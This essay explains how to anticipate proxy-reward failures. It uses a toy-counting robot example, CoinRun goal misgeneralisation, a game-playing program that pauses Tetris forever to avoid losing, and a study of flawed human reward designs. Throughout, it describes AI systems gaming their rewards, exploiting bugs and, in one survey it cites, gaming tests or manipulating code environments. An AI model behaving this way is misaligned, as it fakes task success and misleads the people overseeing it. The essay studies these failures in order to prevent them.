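# Predicting how a proxy reward will fail before deployment

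## What does it mean for an objective to break, and what would count as foreseeing it?

Reinforcement learning trains AI systems by trial and error. The system acts, its behaviour receives a numerical score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. Much of the method's appeal is that the designer doesn't have to explain how to do the task, only decide what earns a high score. Often the score is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. The objective breaks when a system becomes very good at earning the score while doing the real job badly or not at all. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) collects 26 accounts of AI systems that surprised the researchers who worked on them, and many describe failures of this kind. The researchers' surprise raises the question of what they could have known beforehand.

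### A robot paid by the item

A designer wants a household robot to keep her living room tidy, which is her *intended objective*. Tidiness is hard to define in code, so she gives the robot one point each time it drops an item into a toy bin. The points are the *reward*, and they are a *proxy reward* because they stand in for tidiness. The *grader* is whatever awards the points. Here it is a sensor that counts objects falling into the bin, but it could be a program that checks answers, another AI model, or a person watching a video. The *environment* is everything the robot acts in, including the room, the toys, the bin, and the sensor with its faults.

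A *policy* is a rule that fixes what the robot does in each situation. Training amounts to a search among policies for one with a high *return*, meaning the total reward over a whole run. Designers usually count later rewards for less, so if the robot earns r₀ at the first step, r₁ at the next and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1.

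Suppose ten toys lie on the floor. One policy puts them all away, earning ten points, and then earns nothing more because the floor is clear. A second policy puts them all away, tips them back out of the bin, and starts again. If the run lasts long enough for five rounds, the second policy collects fifty points before discounting. Since both policies earn the same first ten points, the second has the higher discounted return for any γ above zero. Tipping the bin is an *exploit*, a specific behaviour that earns proxy reward without serving the intended objective. If training finds and reinforces it, the result is *reward hacking*, in which the points go up while the room stays messy.

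The sensor and the training algorithm both worked correctly throughout. The same reward might have caused no trouble if the bin had been bolted to the floor. Nobody can judge a reward function apart from its environment, a lesson Dharna and colleagues draw from a well-known agent that steered a racing boat in circles to hit reappearing targets.

One reason to use a proxy is that the intended objective may be achieved too rarely to learn from. Dharna and colleagues give the example of NetHack, a dungeon game that a player wins by fetching an amulet from the bottom of the dungeon and bringing it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but a beginner practically never wins, so a learner that gets points only for winning gets no points and learns nothing. Researchers therefore tend to train on the game score, which also goes up for smaller things like killing monsters and collecting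 gold. In a 2021 competition, many of the high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters there repeatedly.

Other objectives are too hard to measure. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, give the example of recommender systems, where engineers might care about users' well-being but have clicks and viewing time to work with. Designers also make mistakes. Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021), in *Alignment of Language Agents*, describe misspecification as a gap between the ideal specification, which is what the designer intended, and the design specification, which is what she implemented. The gap can come from a bug or from a detail she didn't think of. They also point out that organisations were making the same mistake long before AI, and describe it with a phrase from 1975, "rewarding A, while hoping for B".

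The general principle is called Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who made the point about monetary policy. It is usually worded as "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, the count of toys in the bin tracks tidiness well until something starts working to raise the count. But the law is a rather blunt forecasting tool. Nearly all rewards are imperfect, so knowing that one is imperfect is little help in predicting whether it will do harm. Pan and colleagues deliberately built nine flawed proxies, and they reported that four of them did not harm the true reward.

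### Broken proxy, poor skill or wrong goal

Suppose the designer comes home after a week and finds toys everywhere. She should check how many points the robot earned before she blames the reward. If it earned very few and spent its time stuck against the sofa, it is unskilled, and more training will probably help. If it earned many, the proxy has failed, and more training will probably make things worse.

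A system can also learn the wrong objective from a correct reward, and its training score will not reveal this. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it got ten points for reaching a coin and nothing for anything else. That reward is correct if the aim is an agent that gets coins. But in every training level the coin was at the far right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go right" earned identical points, and the agent learned to go right. When the researchers moved the coin elsewhere, the agent generally ignored it and ran competently to the end of the level. Placing the coin at random in just 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem, without any change to the reward.

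*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) shows both a loss of skill and a wrong goal in the same agent. The agent's task was to visit coloured spheres in a certain order, which it could learn during training by following an expert bot. When the researchers turned its view upside down, it lost its skill, getting stuck near the top of the map and doing nothing coherent. When they instead replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal. It followed the bot deftly around every obstacle while its reward sank further below zero, though it would have scored better by standing still. Its observations included its own past reward, so it had the information it needed to change course.

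The distinction determines where a designer should look for a failure in advance. She would find nothing wrong with the CoinRun reward however long she studied it, because the ambiguity was in the training levels. With the toy-counting robot, she could predict the failure from the reward and the room alone. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both problems can occur at once, when a designer specifies the wrong objective and the system then generalises it badly. Researchers also draw the boundary differently. Kenton and colleagues count a failure to say what the system should do outside its training situations as a form of misspecification, whereas Shah and colleagues reserve the term "goal misgeneralisation" for cases in which the specification was right.

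### Where a proxy departs from the objective

Pan and colleagues sort misspecified rewards into three kinds, and their traffic example makes the differences easy to see. Say a city wants short commutes and gentle acceleration, the latter to keep carbon emissions down. If T is the average commute time and A the amount of acceleration, the intended reward is

R = −(aT + bA)

with a and b for how much the city cares about each.

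*Misweighting* means the reward includes the right terms but gives them the wrong relative importance. If the designer sets b too low, cars will save a few seconds by burning a lot of fuel. For the robot, an example would be a reward that deducts too few points for broken mugs.

An *ontological* misspecification replaces the right concept with a different measure. For example, congestion can mean long commutes or low average speed. The two usually go together, but they can diverge at a motorway ramp. If a few cars on the ramp never merge, traffic on the main road flows faster and average speed rises, but the people in the stopped cars never get to work. Some of the policies that Pan and colleagues trained did this. Counting items dropped into a bin when the aim is a tidy room is the same type of error.

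A proxy with misspecified *scope* measures the right thing, but over too small an area or too short a time. A city that can only afford to monitor its highways may push the congestion onto local streets. A cleaning robot whose camera covers only the living room may score well by throwing everything into the hall.

These categories overlap somewhat. In a simulation of pandemic policy, one of Pan and colleagues' proxies omitted political cost, which they classify as an ontological error. Omitting a term is mathematically the same as giving it a weight of zero, so the error could also be called extreme misweighting. The labels are still useful because each suggests where to look for damage, though not what behaviour will appear there. For an underweighted term, the place to look is whatever the proxy now penalizes too little. For a substituted measure, it is the situations where the two measures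 disagree, and for a narrow scope, it is the area just outside the sensor's range.

### Four predictions

Someone who says "I knew this would happen" could mean that they made any of at least four different predictions, listed below roughly from easiest to hardest.

1. *That the proxy will fail.* Training on the proxy will leave the intended objective worse off than some stated alternative, such as a robot that trained for half as long. Without an alternative to compare against, the claim is too vague to be wrong. A correct prediction at this level is a reason to hold back, or to watch closely.

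2. *What kind of failure it will be.* The forecaster names the part of the intended objective that will suffer, or the route by which the system will get its undeserved points. Pan and colleagues' three kinds are one way to sort the possibilities. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how evaluations of language models go wrong, sorts them by mechanism: exploiting a learned reward, gaming a set of tests, manipulating the environment in which code runs, or neglecting qualities that nobody measures. A forecast of this sort can tell a designer which part of the reward to rewrite.

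3. *Which exact behaviour will appear.* The description has to be specific enough that somebody watching a recording could say yes or no. "It will game the count" doesn't qualify. "It will tip the bin over and refill it" does, and a designer can block that particular move.

4. *When it will appear.* This means naming the *onset*, the training step at which an exploit becomes common, and "common" needs a threshold. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, put it at the first step where at least half of the system's sampled attempts show hacking. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, count an exploit as under way once its share of test answers has risen by five percentage points and stayed there for two checks in a row. The same training run could have a much earlier onset by the second definition than by the first.

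The order is only a rule of thumb. Someone who already knows about a loophole, perhaps because they put it there, may only need to predict the timing.

Back to the robot. Its designer is no fool, and before switching it on she writes down three predictions. The count will fail as a measure of tidiness. It will fail because it pays for activity, so the robot will make work for itself. In particular, it will tip over the bin. She bolts the bin to the floor and goes to work. When she returns, the robot has emptied the bookcase and is dropping her books into the bin one at a time. She was right that the proxy would fail and right about the kind of failure. She was wrong about the behaviour, and her one precaution rested on the behaviour. Had she acted on her second prediction instead, say by paying the robot according to how closely the room matched a photograph of itself when tidy, she would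 at least have removed the reason to make work. (She would also have a new proxy to worry about.)

Yudkowsky's *Unforeseen maximum* explains why this kind of mistake is so easy to make. The designer thinks of a set of policies, D, but the system can reach a larger set, S. She looks for the policy in D with the highest proxy reward and expects to get that one, but the system searches all of S. If any policy in S but outside D scores higher, a thorough enough search will find it, and her prediction will fail.

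Yudkowsky is writing about optimists, whose D contains mostly pleasant things. His example is a 2009 talk in which the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise how much it learns to compress its sensory data, and expected this to lead to science and art. Yudkowsky replied that a device which encrypts long, regular streams of ones and zeros, and then reveals the key, would produce far more compression than any amount of art. Pessimists also have a D, but with nastier things in it.

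This makes the first prediction easier to establish than the third. To show that a proxy fails under perfect optimisation, the designer needs only one exploit that outscores every acceptable policy. Any policy that scores even higher must also be unacceptable. Bin-tipping would therefore show that the count was a bad reward, even if no robot ever tipped a bin. To predict the exact behaviour, she needs to have the top-scoring policy on her list. Real training makes this harder still, because it doesn't reliably find the top-scoring policy and tends to settle on whatever rewarded behaviour it happens to find. Lyu and colleagues point out that, when AI models are used as graders, knowing which bad answers a grader accepts isn't enough to predict which of them a policy will find.

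### What makes a setting unfamiliar

A proxy that has worked well for months can still fail in a new setting. A new environment is the most obvious kind of new setting, but there are others. For example, a robot might train in a room with bare shelves and then move to a house with a full bookcase, where the same reward favours a different policy.

The available actions can change while the room stays the same, as when a robot that could only push things gets an arm that can lift the bin. The optimiser can also get stronger with nothing else changing. Tipping a bin may take thirty movements in the right order, none of which earns a point until the toys start going back in. A short training run may never find that sequence, while a longer run, or one with a larger network, does. Arbital's *Context disaster* treats both changes as cases of "more possibilities, more problems": an AI that becomes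 smarter or gains more material options chooses from a wider space, and the option that scores best there may be worse for the people who built it.

New actions and stronger optimisers both enlarge S, while a new environment changes how much each policy in S earns. Pan and colleagues do not separate the first two. They define optimisation power as the effective space of policies that the agent can search, and count model size, training steps, available actions and the quality of the agent's observations as contributing to it. This is sensible for measuring how a system's behaviour shifts as it becomes more capable, but separating new actions from stronger optimisers helps when trying to predict the shift. The designer can read the robot's new actions off a specification sheet before she installs the arm, but she has no similar list of the policies that another million steps of training will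 find.

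## Why did a game-playing program pause Tetris, and could its designer have known?

A program with only a few possible actions can still surprise its designer. *The First Level of Super Mario Bros. is Easy with Lexicographic Orderings* (Murphy, 2013) describes a program that plays games for the Nintendo Entertainment System, a 1980s console whose controller has eight buttons, including Start, which pauses the game. When Murphy ran the program on Tetris, it stacked the falling pieces terribly and never completed a line. Just before the next piece would have ended the game, it pressed Start and left the game paused. Murphy calls the bad play unsurprising but doesn't claim to have expected the pause.

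The paper appeared on 1 April at SIGBOVIK, a joke conference, with a disclaimer that the work was real. It is a good case to study because Murphy wrote down so much of what went wrong. Unusually, he built a program, learnfun, to derive the proxy reward from a recording of a person playing, rather than writing the reward himself. His second program, playfun, searches for button presses that score well on that reward.

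### Turning a recording into an objective

The NES has 2,048 bytes of general-purpose memory, and each byte holds a whole number from 0 to 255. Its games usually keep each important value in a fixed place. In Super Mario Bros., for example, one byte holds the current world and the next holds the level. Murphy assumed that winning makes some of these numbers go up, so learnfun ignores the picture and sound and looks for bytes that rise during the recording.

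A single byte often isn't enough. After World 1-4 Mario moves on to World 2-1, so the level byte drops from 4 to 1 at a moment of obvious progress. Murphy's solution is to compare the two bytes in *lexicographic order*, the way a dictionary orders words. The world counts first, and the level only breaks ties:

(w₁, l₁) < (w₂, l₂) if w₁ < w₂, or if w₁ = w₂ and l₁ < l₂

By this rule (1, 4) comes before (2, 1), as it should.

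The same rule works for longer lists of bytes. To build one, learnfun starts with an empty list and repeatedly adds a byte chosen at random from those that qualify. It checks only the pairs of consecutive frames in which every byte already on the list stays the same. A byte qualifies if it rises across at least one of those pairs and never falls across any of them. When no byte qualifies, the list is finished. One list that learnfun built from 4,000 frames of Mario, about 67 seconds of play, has more than forty bytes.

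But good play doesn't always increase the numbers. Mario sometimes has to back up to get around an obstacle, which lowers the number for his position. So learnfun builds many lists. Fifty come from the whole recording, some from a tenth of it at a time, and some from widely spaced frames, such as every hundredth.

Each list then gets a weight. learnfun takes all the different values that the list had during the recording, sorts them, and gives each frame a number V between 0 and 1 for how high its value comes. The weight is

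weight = V(last frame) − V(first frame)

and learnfun discards any list whose weight is negative. Murphy's ideal is a list that starts at its lowest value, ends at its highest and climbs steadily in between. That is a fair description of progress through a game, but it is also a perfect description of a clock. A pair of bytes that counts frames will climb steadily however badly anyone plays, and the formula gives it a weight close to 1.

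Murphy plotted some of the learned objectives but avoided looking closely at what was in them. In a footnote, he says he never checked whether Mario's score was part of every list, because he didn't want to be tempted to tailor the method to one game. This was reasonable, since the method was meant to need no knowledge of the game, but it meant that he ran a proxy reward without having examined it closely.

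### Searching for the next button

playfun runs the game in an emulator, a piece of software that imitates the console. The emulator can save the state of the game and return to it later, and the same presses always produce the same result. Murphy first tried picking the best-scoring buttons one frame at a time. At best, Mario twitched on the spot, because a single press rarely changes anything important by the next frame.

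The version that worked borrows from the human player. It cuts the recorded presses into chunks of ten frames, or a sixth of a second, which Murphy calls *motifs*. It strings motifs together at random, using the common ones more often, to make forty longer sequences, which he calls *futures*. Each future lasts between 50 and 800 frames, so the longest look about 13 seconds ahead. playfun then repeats these steps:

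1. Take the first ten frames of each future as a candidate for the next move.
2. From the saved state, try each candidate, and play out all the futures from wherever it leads.
3. Compare the memory at the end of each future with the memory at the start, using the weighted lists. A candidate's score depends on the futures in which the objectives go up.
4. Commit to the best candidate, throw out the futures that did worst, and replace some of them with altered copies of the best one.

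This takes about an hour of computing for sixteen seconds of play. No step refers to winning, losing or dying. A death affects the choice only if it lowers the numbers on the lists and happens early enough for some future to reach it.

While developing the search, Murphy sometimes saw the motif "press no buttons" crowd out all the others, until every future consisted of waiting. He attributed this to frame counters and the byte that tracks the position in the music, which both increase even when nothing happens. He responded by capping the weight any motif could reach and keeping some futures completely random, but the counters stayed in the objective.

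### The same settings on other games

Murphy tuned everything on Super Mario Bros. The final version of playfun always finished World 1-1, finished World 1-2 in each of about three attempts, and had limited success with World 1-3. It also exploited a bug in which the game counts any contact with an enemy as a stomp if Mario is moving downward, even when the enemy is above him. Playfun used the extra bounce to get Mario onto a platform he would otherwise have missed. At the start of World 1-3, it jumped straight into the first easy pit. Murphy guesses that this was the best future available. Dying set Mario back only one screen, the objective didn't include his lives, and the other futures probably weren't making progress.

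Murphy then ran the same settings on other games and reported the first attempt at each. In Pac-Man, the program slipped in and out of tiny gaps between ghosts, but it died with 13 dots left, once it was too far from them for any future it simulated to reach one. In The Karate Kid, the player has to lower the opponent's health, which learnfun cannot represent because it only tracks numbers that go up. Even so, the program got further than Murphy's recording had.

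The program played Bubble Bobble, in which a small dinosaur traps monsters in bubbles, better than Murphy expected. It wasted its early lives, apparently because dying was a quick way back to the corner where the dinosaur starts. On its last life it played more carefully and paused when things looked bad. It once stayed paused for about a thousand frames, until a randomly generated future happened to look good, then unpaused and quickly killed three monsters. Murphy explains that starting this game takes two presses of Start, so the second press was included in the motifs. He adds that a paused game probably looked like modest progress because some bytes, such as the one tracking the position in the music, were still advancing.

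The program did very badly at Tetris, starting with the menus. It kept entering the menu and backing out to the title screen, and took several seconds to start a game. Murphy called its placement of pieces "worse than random". It made a few sensible moves as the stack neared the top, then paused the game.

### Reconstructing the pause

Murphy explains the pausing in Bubble Bobble but only describes it in Tetris, so the explanation that follows is a tentative reconstruction. It uses facts about the program and the game that someone could have learned before the run.

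Start was available. Tetris has several menus to get through, and Murphy confirms that the button was among the motifs.

The objective included values that track elapsed time. In Murphy's plot of the Tetris objectives, some rise perfectly smoothly through the whole recording, and he took these to be frame counters. Data Crystal's *Tetris (NES, Nintendo)/RAM map*, a wiki page listing what the game stores in each byte, includes such a counter.

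Placing a piece also raised some of the numbers, though the reason is less clear than Murphy suggests. He says that placing a piece earns a few points. According to *Nintendo NES Tetris bugs and mechanics explained*, a piece that doesn't complete a line earns points only if the player holds Down for long enough as it lands. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris*, which works from the game's machine code, agrees that Down has to stay pressed until the piece locks. But the game also counts the pieces it deals, in total and by shape, and those counts go up however the last piece landed. The jumps in Murphy's plot, which he attributed to the score, could equally have come from these counts.

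Losing, on the other hand, would have lowered many of the numbers. A lost game leads back to the menus, and a new one starts with a score of zero. The first fifth of Murphy's recording was menus and the rest was play. Any list that learnfun built from the whole recording must never fall from one frame to the next, so it ranks the menus no higher than the play that followed. Returning to something like the menus will therefore tend to lower a list's value. It won't for every list, because some bytes keep their values after a loss. *Applying Artificial Intelligence to Nintendo Tetris* notes, for instance, that the total count of pieces carries over from one game to the next.

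With these facts, we can roughly compare dropping the last piece with pausing. Let c be the total weight of the lists that track clocks, p the total weight of those that track pieces or points, and g the total weight of those that rank play above the menus. For simplicity, suppose that a future's score is the total weight of the lists that rose minus the total weight of those that fell, and that the future is long enough to reach the menus if the game ends.

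| Lists that follow | Place a piece with room to spare | Drop the last piece and lose | Pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clocks | +c | +c | +c |
| Pieces or points | +p | +p at best | 0 |
| Play rather than menus | 0 | −g | 0 |
| Total | c + p | c + p − g at best | c |

While there is room on the board, placing a piece scores better than pausing, because p is positive. When the next piece would lose the game, pausing scores better as long as g is greater than p, meaning that losing subtracts more than the last piece adds. So a program scored this way should pile up pieces quickly and pause at the end, which is what happened. It should also stay paused, since pressing Start again leads to the outcome in the middle column. Random button presses could still rescue the dinosaur in Bubble Bobble, but they have almost no chance of saving a Tetris game when the board is filled to the top and no line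 is close to completion.

Murphy doesn't report the values of c, p and g, so the condition that g exceeds p is a guess. The table also assumes that the clocks keep running while Tetris is paused. If they stopped, pausing would score zero, and it would score highest only if losing lowered the score by more than c + p. Anyone with the emulator could check this by pausing the game and watching the memory. A better test would be to remove the clocks from the objective and rerun the program, which Murphy doesn't report doing.

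### Why expecting bad play was not enough

To predict the pause, Murphy would have had to combine facts from different sources. Start was among the motifs because his recording included menus. The clocks had high weights because of learnfun's formula, and whether they ran during a pause depended on the game's code. The program could pause in time only because playfun's settings let it look several seconds ahead. Changing any one of these facts would change the forecast. Without Start, the program would have lost. If placing pieces had not raised any of the values it was rewarded for, it might have paused immediately. If the futures had regularly included completed lines, it could have kept playing.

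"It will play badly" is a safe prediction because it is true in almost all of those cases, but it doesn't narrow down what the program will do. It means only that the program will score fewer points and clear fewer lines than a competent player, which can happen in a great many ways. Someone imagining bad Tetris will probably imagine bad stacking. They could easily overlook the Start button, because people use it to step away from the game and don't think of it as a move.

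Super Mario Bros. was also a poor guide to what the program would do in Tetris. Murphy's explanation for Bubble Bobble suggests that only a second press of Start gets into the motifs. If so, the program may never have had a way to pause Mario, which needs one press to begin. The program preferred whichever future left the numbers highest. In Mario, where it had lives to spare, this led it to jump into a pit when its other options looked poor. In Tetris, where it had no spare lives, the same preference led it to pause the game forever. A forecaster who had seen only the Mario deaths might have expected it to throw away its Tetris games too.

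The Bubble Bobble run would have been a much better guide to what happened in Tetris if Murphy had seen it first. In that run, the program paused on its last life when it was in trouble, and in Tetris the player is always on the last life. Murphy says he stopped the run because it was getting "pretty pausey" and he wanted to see some other games. Tetris may have been one of them, but the paper doesn't give the order of the runs.

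The paper also doesn't record any forecast made before the results. Murphy wrote "unsurprisingly" after he had seen the result, so his judgment could have been affected by hindsight bias, the tendency to find a known outcome more predictable than it was. There is also some evidence that his expectations weren't especially reliable. He was surprised that Bubble Bobble worked at all, since it has no obvious direction of travel and few quick rewards. Tetris is similar in both respects, so anyone reasoning this way would have predicted failure for both games and been wrong about Bubble Bobble. Murphy's *Learnfun and Playfun*, the abstract of a conference talk, accurately describes some of the results as impressive and some as "hilariously bad", but it gives no way to tell beforehand which games will be which.

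The designer could more easily have predicted the kind of failure than the pause itself. He had already seen waiting take over the search, and he knew that the counters were the cause. He could fairly easily have inferred that the program would stall, if it could, whenever every move looked bad. That prediction covers both Bubble Bobble and Tetris, and it would have led him to look for ways to stall. An obvious one is the Start button, which pauses the game. His cap on the motif weights made one form of waiting less likely, but the objective still rewarded waiting in general, much as the household robot still earned a point per item after the toy bin was bolted down.

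The more direct repair would be to stop rewarding the clocks. After reading the paper, Patashu suggested in *Bot that plays NES games by making numbers go higher*, a discussion on a forum for computer-assisted game playing, that the program could detect which numbers rise whatever it does and gradually give them less weight. But Patashu also saw that a counter that always goes up during normal play might stop when the player is dying, which would make it one of the few numbers that distinguish a good move from a fatal one. learnfun might be unable to learn this from the recording, because the person who made it may never have died in the game.

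## How well do people foresee the failures of what they design?

Murphy recorded no forecast before he ran his program on Tetris, and he was only one designer. A better test of foresight needs many designers and a task with answers that can be checked. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) ran such a study with 30 people, and more than half submitted a reward that encoded the wrong task.

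### Feeding an agent on a small grid

The task, Hungry Thirsty, takes place on a small grid with food in one corner, water in another and a few walls. At each of 200 steps, the agent can move one square, eat or drink. It is hungry unless it ate on the previous step, and it can eat only when it is at the food and not thirsty. At every step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty, and then stays thirsty until it drinks at the water. The intended objective is to spend as many steps as possible not hungry.

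Participants chose four numbers, one reward for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not, along with a learning algorithm and its settings. A simple correct answer was to give one point whenever the agent is fed and nothing otherwise, and every algorithm on offer could learn from it. All but one participant still added rewards or penalties for other things. This may have been reasonable, because extra rewards can help an agent learn faster and the ten best-performing agents earned their designers a $10 bonus.

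The participants came from four American research universities. Eighteen were PhD students or postdocs, five were research master's students and seven were advanced undergraduates. They counted as experts if they had done research on or with reinforcement learning, or had passed a class that covered it in depth. Each had an hour, trained at least three agents and talked through their reasoning as they worked.

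Booth and colleagues then calculated the best policy for each submitted reward and checked whether it did as well as the best policy for the correct reward. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 of the 30 rewards passed. With the two in opposite corners, only 14 did. So at least 11 of the 16 people whose rewards failed in the opposite-corner layout had written one that worked in the adjacent-corner layout. The layout changed at random each time a participant trained a new agent, so some of them may never have seen the food and water in opposite corners.

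The paper also reports that 68% of participants *overfit* their reward, meaning they tailored it to one learning algorithm at the expense of others. Reading this as 68% of everyone would be misleading.

The figure of 15 out of 22 covers only participants who tried several rewards and submitted one that passed in the easy layout. Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward these people had tried, using three standard algorithms, and counted the final choice as overfit if an earlier one beat it by a wide margin under any of the three. One participant abandoned a reward that scored about 138,000 with one of the algorithms for one that scored about 1,000. The test shows that people threw away rewards that would have worked better with a standard algorithm. It did not include the participants' own algorithms and settings, so their final choices may or may not have suited the algorithms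 they had picked.

An experiment without human participants gives better evidence that a reward's success depends on how the agent learns. Booth and colleagues trained agents on 5,196 rewards, changing only the discount factor, γ, and ranked the rewards by how well the agents did at the real task. The rankings at γ = 0.99 and γ = 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a correlation of 0.07, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation. Chance differences between training runs would lower this number somewhat, but the most extreme cases persisted when the researchers ran them 1,000 more times. A designer who has seen a reward work in one training set-up therefore has little evidence about how it will do in another.

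### Good moments and bad totals

Booth and colleagues attribute the wrong rewards mainly to people judging each state by itself, while the algorithm maximises the total reward over time. About 83% of participants ranked the four states from best to worst and gave each a number to match. Only 30% mentioned how rewards add up over time.

One participant gave the best state, fed and not thirsty, a reward of 1, and the worst, hungry and thirsty, a reward of −1. Because they thought avoiding thirst mattered more than avoiding hunger, they gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. Each number is fairly sensible as a rating of a single moment.

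Now suppose that the food is nine steps from the water. The agent walks to the food, eats ten times, gets thirsty and walks back. Ignoring discounting, the trip earns roughly

9 × 0.3 + 10 × 1 + 9 × (−1) = 3.7

over 28 steps. If the agent had stayed at the water and kept drinking, it would have earned

28 × 0.3 = 8.4

or about 5 after allowing for the steps on which thirst briefly returns. And this was a lucky trip, since the agent has only a 39% chance of reaching the food before it gets thirsty. So the best policy is to stand at the water and never eat, which scores zero on the intended objective. The household robot's reward has the same flaw. A toy in the bin is better than a toy on the floor, but a point for each one adds up to a reason to tip the bin out.

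Noticing the problem didn't always prevent it. Another participant warned that a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty was "not the way to go", because the agent would collect it at the water instead of looking for food. Yet the reward function this participant submitted gave 0.5 for that state, and it failed in the hard layout for that reason. The paper doesn't report whether the remark came before the submission, so the participant may have seen the danger too late. They may also have thought they had fixed it by shrinking the penalty for being hungry and thirsty, which the remark also mentions.

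### What people leave off the list

Designers who think about failure usually begin by listing the ways it could happen. Psychologists have studied how people treat such lists when they are incomplete. A *fault tree* sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches, and engineers use it to estimate how likely the failure is. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978), in *Fault Trees*, used one that showed why a car might fail to start.

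One group of students saw the full tree, with six named branches and a seventh for "all other problems". Another group saw the tree without the branches for the starting system, the ignition system and mischief. The instructions warned both groups that the named branches probably didn't cover everything. Each person then estimated how many of every 100 starting failures belonged to each branch. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the averages, shown here as percentages.

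| Branch | Full tree (93 people) | Pruned tree (29 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Battery | 26 | 43 |
| Fuel system | 19 | 31 |
| Engine | 8 | 12 |
| Starting system | 20 | absent |
| Ignition system | 14 | absent |
| Mischief | 5 | absent |
| All other problems | 8 | 14 |

The second group would have put 47% in the last row if they had allowed for the missing branches. Instead, they assigned most of the missing share to the battery and the fuel system. A third group, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, gave "all other problems" 23% when it should have had 61%. In a follow-up study, people who saw pruned trees also judged starting failures less likely overall. A designer with a short list of exploits may therefore overestimate the share of failures those exploits will cause and underestimate the chance that the reward will fail at all.

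The researchers repeated the experiment with professional mechanics who had about 15 years of experience on average. The mechanics gave "all other problems" 22% when it should have had 44%. Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive as lay people, which seems a little harsh. By their figures, the mechanics moved about two-fifths of the missing share to "all other problems", while the students with the comparable tree moved about one-sixth. The groups of mechanics were small (13 and 16 people), but *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment* also reports that people who knew more about the subject were less biased, though they still didn't adjust fully.

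Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for this. People may fail to think of the missing causes. They may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, and so file a faulty starter motor under "battery". Or they may trust that whoever drew the diagram included the important causes. The third explanation applies mainly to designers who work from someone else's checklist. The first applies equally to designers who write their own, because they leave out the exploits they can't think of.

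### Why "something else" seems unlikely

Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, offer a general account of why people neglect the last branch. In their theory, people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain amount of *support*, or strength of evidence as the person sees it. If s(A) is the support for one hypothesis and s(B) the support for its alternative, the judged probability of A is

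P(A, B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B))

Tversky and Koehler assume that *unpacking* a vague description into a list of specific cases usually increases its support. Suppose the robot's designer gives "it will tidy the room properly" a support of 8 and "it will find some exploit" a support of 2. She will put the chance of an exploit at 2/10, or 20%. Then a colleague asks about the chance that it will tip the bin, drop books into it, wave a toy in front of the sensor or find some other exploit. This describes the same event, but if the examples raise its support to 5, her estimate rises to 5/13, or 38%, even though she has learned nothing new about the robot.

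Doctors also give possibilities less probability when they are grouped together than when they are listed separately. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, asked 59 junior doctors at Stanford about a young woman with abdominal pain. Half of them gave probabilities for gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". The others also had appendicitis and two other diagnoses on their list. The first group gave "none of the above" an average of 50%, while the second group gave the three added diagnoses and "none of the above" a total of 69%. Gastroenteritis fell from 31% on the short list to 16% on the long one.

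A second experiment suggests that the longer list did more than remind the doctors of diseases they had forgotten. Redelmeier and colleagues described a heart-attack patient to 52 experienced physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each of them for the probability of one of four outcomes: dying in hospital, dying within a year of leaving, living for one to ten years, or living for longer than ten. The averages were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. The physicians had not forgotten that a patient might live for six years, but they gave more attention to the outcome they were asked about than to the ones left unstated.

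The extra attention can change what people do as well as what they believe. When Redelmeier and colleagues gave 148 medical students a case of fever and headache, 20% recommended a brain scan if the description mentioned only sinusitis as a possible cause, and 32% did if it also named several more serious conditions. A list of possible exploits might likewise persuade a designer to test a reward that she would otherwise have released untested. But if all the examples are far-fetched, unpacking a category can make it seem less likely.

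### Predictions remembered after the result

The classic experiment on hindsight bias is Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, which first appeared in 1975. According to GreaterWrong's *Hindsight bias*, students read about an 1814 conflict between the British and the Gurkhas and said what probability they would have given to each of four outcomes. Four groups were first told different accounts of how the conflict had supposedly ended, and a fifth group was told nothing about the ending. Fischhoff found that hearing about an outcome made it seem more likely in retrospect, even when the report was false, and that the students were largely unaware of this effect.

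Attempts to repeat the experiment since then have had mixed results. FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists three. Chen and colleagues reproduced the effect in 2021 with 890 participants, but two other attempts failed, including one by Seda and colleagues in 2025, so any particular estimate of the effect's size is unreliable. MediaCat's *I knew it all along* describes a different kind of evidence, from an earlier study in which Fischhoff asked people for the odds of various outcomes of President Nixon's trip to China. After the trip, they remembered giving higher odds to what happened than they actually had.

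Claims that an exploit was obvious deserve suspicion when they are made after the fact, because it's easy to read about the boat that circled for targets and feel that one would have spotted the problem. Designers can guard against this with little effort by writing down a specific forecast before training. This won't make the forecast more accurate, but it will stop them from revising it once they've seen the result.

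### Premortems and checklists

The psychologist Gary Klein popularised the *premortem*, in which a team imagines that its project has already failed and the members write down reasons why. The exercise is meant to provide the benefits of hindsight in advance. For the household robot, the team would imagine that a month from now the robot has thousands of points and the room is a mess, then work backwards. This at least directs their attention to how a high score and a messy room could occur together.

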